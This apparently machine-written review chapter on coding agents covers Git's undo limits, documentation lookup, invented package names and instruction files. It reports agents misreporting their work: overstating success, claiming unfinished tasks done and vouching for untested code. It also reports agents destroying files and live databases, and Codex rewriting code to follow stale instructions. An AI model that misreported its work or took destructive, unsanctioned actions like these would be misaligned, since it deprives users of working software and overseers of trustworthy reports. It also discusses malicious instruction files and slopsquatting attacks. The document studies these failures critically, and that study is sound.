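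A low score does not prove that a grouping is bad, because developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways. The researchers also undid each commit separately and recorded which tests failed. Ideally, a test should fail when they undo one particular commit and no other. On the 151 patches where they could measure this, it held for 91.7% of the failures with GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% with the developers' own. The weakest setup reached 78.0%. The best setup therefore contained the effects of an undo nearly as well as the developers did, even though it often grouped changes differently.

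The experiment covers only tidying up finished work. An agent that commits while it explores may leave a messier history that mixes abandoned ideas with useful changes.

### Learning from past changes

The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. For a faulty line, this is often the commit that introduced the bug, and the rest of that commit may show what its author was trying to do. *HAFixAgent* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave agents this information for 854 Java bugs and 501 Python bugs. The commits all predated the fix, so the history did not contain the solution.

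The researchers tried three ways of presenting the commit: the names of the functions in the files it changed, the faulty function before and after the change, or the full diff. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the strongest model they tested, the best of the three raised the number of repaired bugs from 522 to 545 for Java and from 373 to 377 for Python. Neither increase was statistically significant. The weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next improved much more on the Java bugs, from 129 to 212.

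The paper's "hybrid" result of 684 Java bugs for DeepSeek counts every bug that at least one of the three versions repaired, so it compares three attempts with one. Some of the increase would probably appear if the agent tried three times without any history.

All these agents were also given the location of the faulty lines in advance, which removes much of the work of debugging. Version history may be more useful for deciding whether an odd-looking line is there for a reason, but counting repaired bugs does not measure this directly.

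### What Git cannot restore

In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that acts as a link to another folder, so a command that deletes everything inside the junction can delete the files in the other folder.

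After such an accident, Git can restore any file that someone has committed, as long as the history survives. The history normally sits in a hidden folder inside the project, so the same command can delete it too, and then only a copy on another machine helps. Git has no copy of edits that nobody has saved in it, files outside the repository, or files it is configured to ignore, which often include passwords and local settings.

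Version control does less to protect databases. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026; the quoted words mean "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. A repository usually holds the code that defines a database's tables, so Git could help rebuild an empty database but could not restore the records.

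An agent in Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). A person watching the screen may not be able to stop such a deletion in time, so protection has to be in place beforehand, for example by giving the agent no password for the live database and keeping backups where it cannot delete them.

Special undo features have similar limits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log records only edits made with its own file tools, so the log would not include a deletion made through a terminal command. The agent's developers added automatic Git snapshots at every step that changes files. AgentRewind restores everything in the project folder but cannot reverse a network request or a change in an outside service.

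Git can itself destroy work. In one task used by Zhuang and colleagues, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover coworkers' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords requires discarding old commits of this kind, so the agent will permanently delete the work unless it first restores it to a branch.

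### Being right and being reversible

The measured gains in correctness from version control are uneven. They were small for the strongest model with past commits, and in SWE-Adept they depended on a well-designed tool. But resolve rates don't measure much of what version control is for, because a benchmark counts a wrong patch as one failure however much damage it does. A reviewer can read the diff and reject a wrong patch in minutes if it sits on its own branch, but if the agent makes the same patch directly in a folder with a colleague's unsaved work, the damage may take days to repair.

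Someone still has to notice an error before anyone can revert it, and version control can restore only what the repository contains. The shop can revert the line that turned "19,99" into 1999 with a single command, but it also has to find and refund the customers who paid a hundred times the correct price.

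## What looking up documentation adds and where it fails

A project's Git history records changes to its own code, but most projects also use libraries that other people maintain. A model's knowledge of a library comes from its training data, so it doesn't include later changes. A coding agent that relies on this knowledge may call a function that has since changed, or one that never existed.

Suppose the online shop calculates prices with an imaginary library called `money`. The agent remembers version 1, but the shop has installed version 2:

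| Call the agent writes | Change in version 2 | Result of running it |
|---|---|---|
| `money.to_text("45")` | The function has a new name, `format` | Error: no such function |
| `money.round("19.994", digits=2)` | The `digits` option has a new name, `places` | Error: unknown option |
| `money.round("19.994")` | Exact half-cents go to the nearest even cent by default, not up | 19.99, as before |

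The first two mistakes stop the program at the faulty line, which is why Willison considers invented functions the least harmful kind of hallucination. The third call runs and gives the right answer. But version 1 rounded "19.985" up to 19.99, and version 2 rounds it down to 19.98. A test would reveal this only if it used a price that falls exactly on half a cent, and an agent that doesn't know about the change has little reason to choose one. The library's release notes might describe the change in a single line.

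A test run also reveals little about deprecated functions, which a library's developers advise against using and often plan to remove. A deprecated function normally still works, perhaps with a warning, so the tests pass until an upgrade removes it.

### When documentation contradicts the model's memory

Current documentation can correct all of these mistakes if the model follows it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this on 270 changes to the APIs of popular Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions or commands through which other programs use a piece of software. The libraries' developers had deprecated or removed something in 45 cases, modified something in 128 and added something in 97.

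The researchers chose 11 older models whose training data ended before December 2023, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of CodeLlama. They asked each model for a short program that used the changed function. One prompt only described the change, while another also included the function's full documentation. A separate model judged whether each program at least partly adopted the change. The researchers then ran the programs that did, using the matching version of the library.

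With only the description, 74.6% of the programs adopted the change, and 42.6% of those ran. With the documentation, those figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%. By the paper's counts, the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. A program that runs can still give wrong answers, so these figures would not reflect a mistake like the one in rounding.

Modified functions caused the most trouble, perhaps because their names stay the same and the remembered way of calling them still looks right. One model, CodeLlama-13B, did worse on these functions with the documentation, and the share of its programs that ran fell from 41.9% to 14.3%.

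Telling the models to reason about the documentation first and then check their programs against it raised the share that ran by another 11.3 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the final check. Even so, 195 programs did not adopt the change at all. In one of them, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use `np.unique_values`, which NumPy added in 2024, but it wrote this:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
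```

The new function's name appears only as a variable name. The older function still finds the distinct values correctly, so a test of the result would pass.

In another 781 programs, the model adopted the change but the program failed to run. About a quarter of these failures came from wrong parameters. For example, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's `cubature` function with `rule='genz-malek'`, a setting that does not exist. A coding agent would see this error when it ran the program and could look up the valid settings. The models in this study could not run code, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The study shows that a model can disregard documentation in its prompt, but it does not measure how often current agents do.

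### Documentation for an unfamiliar service

Agents that can run code and read the error messages still benefit from documentation. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks, such as setting up a shared calendar or sorting files. The agents wrote code that used the APIs of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The benchmark grades each task by comparing the service's data before and after, and the agent passes only if it has made every required change and no others.

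Without documentation, the pass rate ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and averaged about 60%. Adding the relevant service's documentation to the prompt raised the average by 7.0 percentage points. A second measure, which gives partial credit and puts more weight on tasks that require many changes, rose by only 2.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pysklo and colleagues infer that documentation helps agents finish simpler tasks but helps less with complex ones. Part of the difference may come from how the two measures work. When an agent has made all but one of the required changes, making the last one turns a failure into a pass but adds little partial credit.

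Box created a natural experiment in July 2025 when it introduced an API for hubs, which are shared collections of content, after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on tasks involving hubs and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 32 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others. Looking something up therefore seems to help most when the model could not have learned it in training.

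In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize research files in a hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called collections and got an empty response. It then listed the collections, found only "Favorites", and claimed to have completed the task. With the documentation, it created a hub, found the files, added them and checked the hub's contents.

Adding documentation sometimes lowered scores. When the prompt contained the manuals for all four services, the average score on Linear tasks fell by 4.0 points, whereas Linear's manual alone had raised it by 1.7. Some models also did worse with only the relevant manual, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on calendar tasks. The researchers always put the text in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether agents would have looked for it themselves.

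### Invented packages

Running code can reveal that a model invented a name, but this is risky when the name is for a package, a library that developers can install with one command. Python packages usually come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload to either, and neither reviews first-time uploads. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install it, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

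If nobody has registered the package name, the installation fails and reveals the agent's mistake. But once an attacker registers it, the same command succeeds and can run the attacker's code before any test begins.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. In an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the newer study, had a rate of 4.8%, close to those of the commercial models.

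Smaller models that run on a developer's own computer can do much worse. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that they invented names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine requests and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to provoke this.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not appear to have exploited this widely. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but the others may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names once used by malware that the registries later removed.

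An attacker's package also passes a check that the package exists, so Raj and Sahu follow this check with a program that looks for suspicious features in the package's name and registry entry. An agent can also look up the installation command in the library's official documentation, which helps when the package name differs from the name used in code. For example, a Python program loads the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Churilov did not test agents that could look up names, and those agents' rates may be much lower.

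### How often agents read documentation

Documentation can help only if the agent reads it. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real working sessions that developers chose to share, most of them with Claude Code. The agents searched, read or wrote documentation in 57% of the sessions, and these actions made up 3.2% of everything recorded.

Most of this activity involved text intended for agents. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md accounted for 35.4% of it, and the agents' own plans and notes for another 25.1%. API references, which describe a library's functions, accounted for 1.3%.

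Agents consulted documentation on their own initiative in 70.2% of cases and in response to a failure in only 7.5%. After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, their first step was more often to read the code (31.0%) or try the same thing again (19.9%) than to read documentation (5.4%).

Agents were also less likely to run tests soon after reading documentation. They ran a test within the next three recorded actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work. An agent may read several documents and write code before it has anything to test, so the difference does not mean that reading discourages testing.

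The 1.3% figure leaves out some of the help agents get with libraries. Gao and Chen could see only files in the repository, so they missed web pages. They also missed the descriptions that programmers write inside source code, and they could not count instruction files that the scaffold loads automatically. A language model assigned many of the document types, and nobody checked those labels by hand.

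Web searches may not fill much of the gap. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents could use the web but did so in less than 1% of their tool calls. A manual check found no case of an agent looking up the known fix. The experiment used Python tasks and models from 2025, and agents may search more when a library is unfamiliar.

### Do instruction files help?

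Agents such as Claude Code and Codex load an instruction file at the start of each session, so it reaches the model even if the agent never searches for documentation. These files typically describe the project's layout, commands and coding conventions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model with and without such files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python projects, whose developers had written instruction files themselves. The table shows the average change in the resolve rate compared with having no file:

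| Instruction file | SWE-bench Lite | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | −0.5 points | −2 points |
| Written by developers | not available | +2.4 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%.

The agents followed instructions in the files. They used uv, a Python package installer, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. On these tasks, following the instructions added work without clearly improving the patches.

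Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear benefit either. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one in every prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Because the experiment used only 17 tasks, it had just a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points.

The failures suggest why the files did not help more. In one task, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code instead tried again after a request had failed. Nothing in the project's file would have corrected this choice. Khatri examined several near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill in designing or writing the code, not knowledge of the project.

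An instruction file can still save time. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. This result covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, but it may help explain why instruction files reduced running time in an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues.

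*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites conflicting results from other evaluations. Such files raised task success in one and made no measurable difference to correctness in another. Khatri suggests that the choice of tasks may explain the conflict. A file can change the outcome only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and these differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline in this way for only one agent.

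These experiments also don't measure everything the files are for. If a file includes an instruction to use the project's logging system instead of `print`, following it may not change the result of any hidden test. It could still matter to maintainers, who rejected some patches in METR's study for ignoring project conventions.

When a program can check a rule, an automatic check may work better than a written instruction. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system that turns rules from AGENTS.md into automatic checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks in place and 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt.

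### Outdated, wrong and malicious documentation

An agent that follows its instructions will also follow outdated ones. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never updated 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after first committing them. In another study, 23% of 356 public repositories had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed.

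Xu and Wu tested how agents handle such files by building 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also changed existing code to follow the file, which broke the original tests in 17 of them. In one case, it replaced a definition that the tests needed to import. Running the original tests would have exposed this damage but not most of the other choices, which left the tests passing.

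Xu and Wu attribute this behavior to how scaffolds present the two sources. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. The model therefore gives an outdated line in the instruction file, such as "Use print() for progress messages", more weight than the current code.

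The researchers then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in every run. But the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has adopted a new convention but not yet converted its old code, the same sentence could lead the agent to keep using the old convention.

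Documentation can also be wrong from the start, or describe a different version from the one installed. Running the code may reveal the conflict but cannot show whether the code or the documentation is wrong. For example, Maaz and colleagues' agent correctly reported NumPy's `wald` function as faulty but was wrong about `easter()`.

Malicious documentation is harder to guard against, because its author wants the agent to act on it. Ranking tool output below instructions offers some protection against malicious text on a web page, but less against a malicious instruction file in a downloaded project, because the scaffold presents that file as an instruction. Developers therefore need to read such a file before they start an agent in an unfamiliar project, and review later changes to it as carefully as changes to the code.

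## Whether agents report truthfully what they checked

The accuracy of an agent's report is a separate question from the quality of its work. An agent can run the tests, check the branch and read the documentation but report the results incorrectly, or it can leave a task unfinished and say so.

Truthful reporting matters more when nobody watches the agent work. A developer who hands over a task and returns an hour later may read only the final message. An agent that takes over the task in a new session may have little other information about what was done.

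Some false reports are blatant. In the Agent-Diff experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to have organized files in a hub it had never created. In other cases, an agent does real work but overstates what that work established.

### What agents get wrong about their own work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases in which a user challenged a statement in a work report and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They compared each disputed claim with the recorded commands and outputs and sorted 339 claims into four categories. They excluded another 56 because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

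| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing the code to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording without ruling out other causes |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

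The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

The agent that reported "Done" had merged the code, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch. But the code never reached the user's pull request, which tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent could have noticed by comparing the latest commit in the pull request with the one it had just pushed.

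Two of the three forms of overstated success were describing the whole job as finished when a required part was missing (110 claims) and promising behavior under conditions that the code did not handle (71 claims). For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100.

In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plugin started there in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

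Check results can also mislead when an agent shortens them. One agent ran a linter, filtered the output down to a line that gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied," and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the linter had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent pushed a fix and reported the production service as "deployed and healthy," but the healthy result belonged to an older version.

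These cases include only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users may be more likely to notice software that doesn't work than a wrong count or a doubtful explanation, so overstated success may make up less than 69.3% of all misreporting.

### How often reports go beyond the evidence

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and examined one report from each, whether or not the user had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Among these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

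The researchers define an unfaithful claim as one that conflicts with the records or goes further than the records justify, so an unfaithful claim can still be true. The agent that blamed the audio function, for example, may have been right, but it presented a guess as an established cause. The 37.24% figure therefore does not measure how many reports contain a false statement or how often agents try to deceive. To mark a claim as unfaithful, the researchers had to identify what the agent asserted beyond the evidence; the absence of a test was not enough.

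The true share in this sample could be higher, because some claims were impossible to settle and the annotators may have missed others. The share could also differ elsewhere, because SWE-chat covers only public repositories whose developers chose to record and share their sessions.

Misreporting creates extra work even when the user catches it. In 286 of the challenged cases, the researchers traced what the user and the agent did to resolve the problem. This took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The minutes exclude the time users spent reading and testing before they replied, but include time spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report.

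Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that difference probably comes from broken software, which annoys people regardless of how the agent describes it.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra and can compare a report with the session's records before a person reads it. It picks out the checkable claims in the report, looks for the evidence behind each and flags any it judges unfaithful. Its instructions are based on the four categories and include checking whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

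The researchers scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags):

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

They calculated F1 once for unfaithful claims and once for faithful ones, and averaged the two to get macro-F1. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published precision and recall imply that about 484 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful. The approximate counts below follow from the same figures:

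| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this discrepancy, which the baseline missed. But it also flagged a claim that installing packages had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterward. The annotators had accepted that claim, since the installation normally creates the file.

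The same team designed the detector and labeled the claims, so the detector and the labels may share mistakes. The test reports also came from the same collection as the cases that inspired the instructions, although the researchers kept the sessions separate. The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, so reviewers can use it to decide where to look but not to confirm that a report is truthful.

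### Lower rates in two other studies

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The researchers used Codex with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The coding agents' work was mostly poor, and the agents they built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden test cases.

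The researchers compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. In 40 reports, the agent claimed to have completed the task, and nine of these claims conflicted with the records. In the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and none conflicted with the records. If the nine conflicts had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the claims of completion would have been less than 2%.

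Admissions of failure therefore seem more believable than claims of success, but 21 reports are too few to show that such admissions are always accurate. If 13% of them were wrong, a sample of 21 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in 20. An agent that admits failure may also make fewer claims that the records could contradict.

Six of the nine conflicts came from tasks in which the agent built something from scratch. In four, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the right files on both practice cases, but the program it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 described its research agent as complete, with all citations working. One round earlier, it had received feedback that both practice cases scored 5 out of 100 and had no matching citations.

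The agents that these coding agents produced sometimes misreported results too. In 13 of 33 runs that added features to an existing agent, the modified agent reported at least one result that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once, but the test environment recorded no such change to the local files, and a file that should have been among them existed only on the remote copy.

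*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) used much smaller tasks. Each task gave an agent a small repository and a one-line instruction. Each had a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. Parikh tested 14 configurations: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and 11 models in OpenCode. Each attempted six scenarios three times.

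Four of the scenarios tested whether an agent would take a shortcut and report the job as done. Most configurations never did this in their 12 runs, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to tell much about a single configuration, because an agent that did this 10% of the time would have a 28% chance of never doing it in 12 runs. The pattern across configurations is stronger evidence that this was rare on these tasks.

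Each agent's final message was separately compared with its command log to count runs in which the agent claimed the tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did.

The other two scenarios tested whether an agent would speak up when a user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code always did and Codex never did. Xu and Wu found a similar difference between them with outdated instruction files. An agent that stays silent may report every command accurately but still leave out what the user most needs to know.

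### Why the rates differ so much

The three studies counted different things:

| Study | Sample | What counted as misreporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from real sessions | Any claim that conflicted with the records or went beyond them | 37% of reports |
| Wang and colleagues | 61 final reports on building and improving agents | A report that the records contradicted | 15% of reports |
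| Parikh | 12 runs on small tasks for each of 14 configurations | Taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done | None for most configurations |

One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and promised that the plugin would start normally. Yang and colleagues counted this as unfaithful because the test had not covered the real program. Wang and colleagues would probably not have counted it, because nothing in the records at that point contradicted it. Parikh would not have counted it either, because the agent had run a real test and taken no obvious shortcut.

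Longer reports are also more likely to contain an overstatement. Suppose an agent overstates one claim in 20, independently each time. The chance that a report contains at least one overstatement is 5% with one claim, 26% with six and 46% with 12. The reports used to test FaithDetector averaged nearly six checkable claims. An agent that says only "Fixed" overstates less often, but it also tells the user less.

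Real sessions also offer more ways to go wrong than Parikh's small repositories, where it was clear when a task was finished. A developer may ask an agent to update a pull request, deploy a service and repair a page with several similar forms, and each of these can exist in more than one version. The studies also cover different models. SWE-chat first appeared in April 2026, so many of its sessions probably involve models that have since been replaced.

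For these reasons, the lower figures are not evidence that agents have become more honest. A team would have to check a sample of its own agent's reports, using one definition throughout, to know how far to trust them.

### How often developers check

The harm from a wrong report depends on whether anyone checks it. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 people, mostly software engineers, who had used AI at work. In October 2025, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it, and another 27% somewhat agreed. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust such code to work correctly.

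Sonar sells software for checking code, so it benefits if people think that developers check too little. In the headline of its press release, Sonar (2026) wrote "Only 48% Verify It", but that figure is the share of respondents who completely agreed that they *always* check. In the full survey, 95% of respondents said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting what AI produces.

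The review site Techreviewer surveyed senior developers and technology executives in 19 countries. BetaNews' *Developers more productive with AI but only 18 percent fully trust it* reports that a somewhat higher share, 62%, always verify generated code manually.

Two surveys from later in 2026 deal more directly with agents, but neither covers checking what agents report. *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals that the programming website Stack Overflow ran in late April. It found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own and that 60% stop agents from making system changes without approval. A developer who approves an action in advance still doesn't know whether the agent will describe the result correctly.

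Between May and July, JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. The developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). About 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. Developers with that much agent-written code to review have a strong reason to rely on the agent's summary.

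These figures all come from developers describing their own habits. They cover checking code or supervising agents, not comparing an agent's report of its work with the records of what it did. A developer could read every line of a diff and still believe an agent's false claim that the tests had passed.

### What makes a report checkable

"Fixed price parsing. All tests pass." gives a reader almost nothing to check. For the online shop's first repair, a more useful report might look like this:

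```
Change:      parse_price now removes commas (diff attached)
Version:     commit 4f2a9c1, no uncommitted changes
Command:     pytest tests/test_prices.py
Output:      2 passed in 0.03s (exit code 0)
Not tested:  decimal commas such as "19,99"; the checkout page
```

The reader can see from the command that the agent ran only one test file. The command would also show a filter like the one that hid most of the linter's output. The reader can judge the result directly from the raw output and exit code.

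The commit's hash ties the result to one version, so it would have revealed that the service reported as "deployed and healthy" was still running older code. The diff shows whether the described changes exist. In one SWE-chat case, an agent claimed to have added a new tooltip in seven places in a program, but in one of them it had only imported the tooltip's code without using it.

The last line may be the most useful, because agents often overstate success by leaving it out. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin should have reported that startup worked with a stand-in but was untested in the real program. The user would then have had the useful result and known what to try next. Similarly, anyone at the shop who knew about European prices would see from the report above that the work was not finished, even though both tests had passed.

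When the model writes the report of what it checked, it can invent test output as easily as any other text. The scaffold could therefore copy the command, output and commit hash from its own log, so that the model writes only the explanation. Continuous integration can also rerun the command on the same commit. A person or a separate detector still has to check that the explanation follows from the results.

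Developers who score or train agents on their reports also have to avoid rewarding silence, because an agent that loses points only for unfaithful claims can get a perfect score by claiming nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing any scoring method on three reports about the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that is needlessly vague. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate report should get the best score for reporting. In the tooltip example, the accurate report would list six places as finished and the seventh as incomplete. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores makes agents more truthful, and an agent might learn to word unfaithful claims so that the detector misses them.
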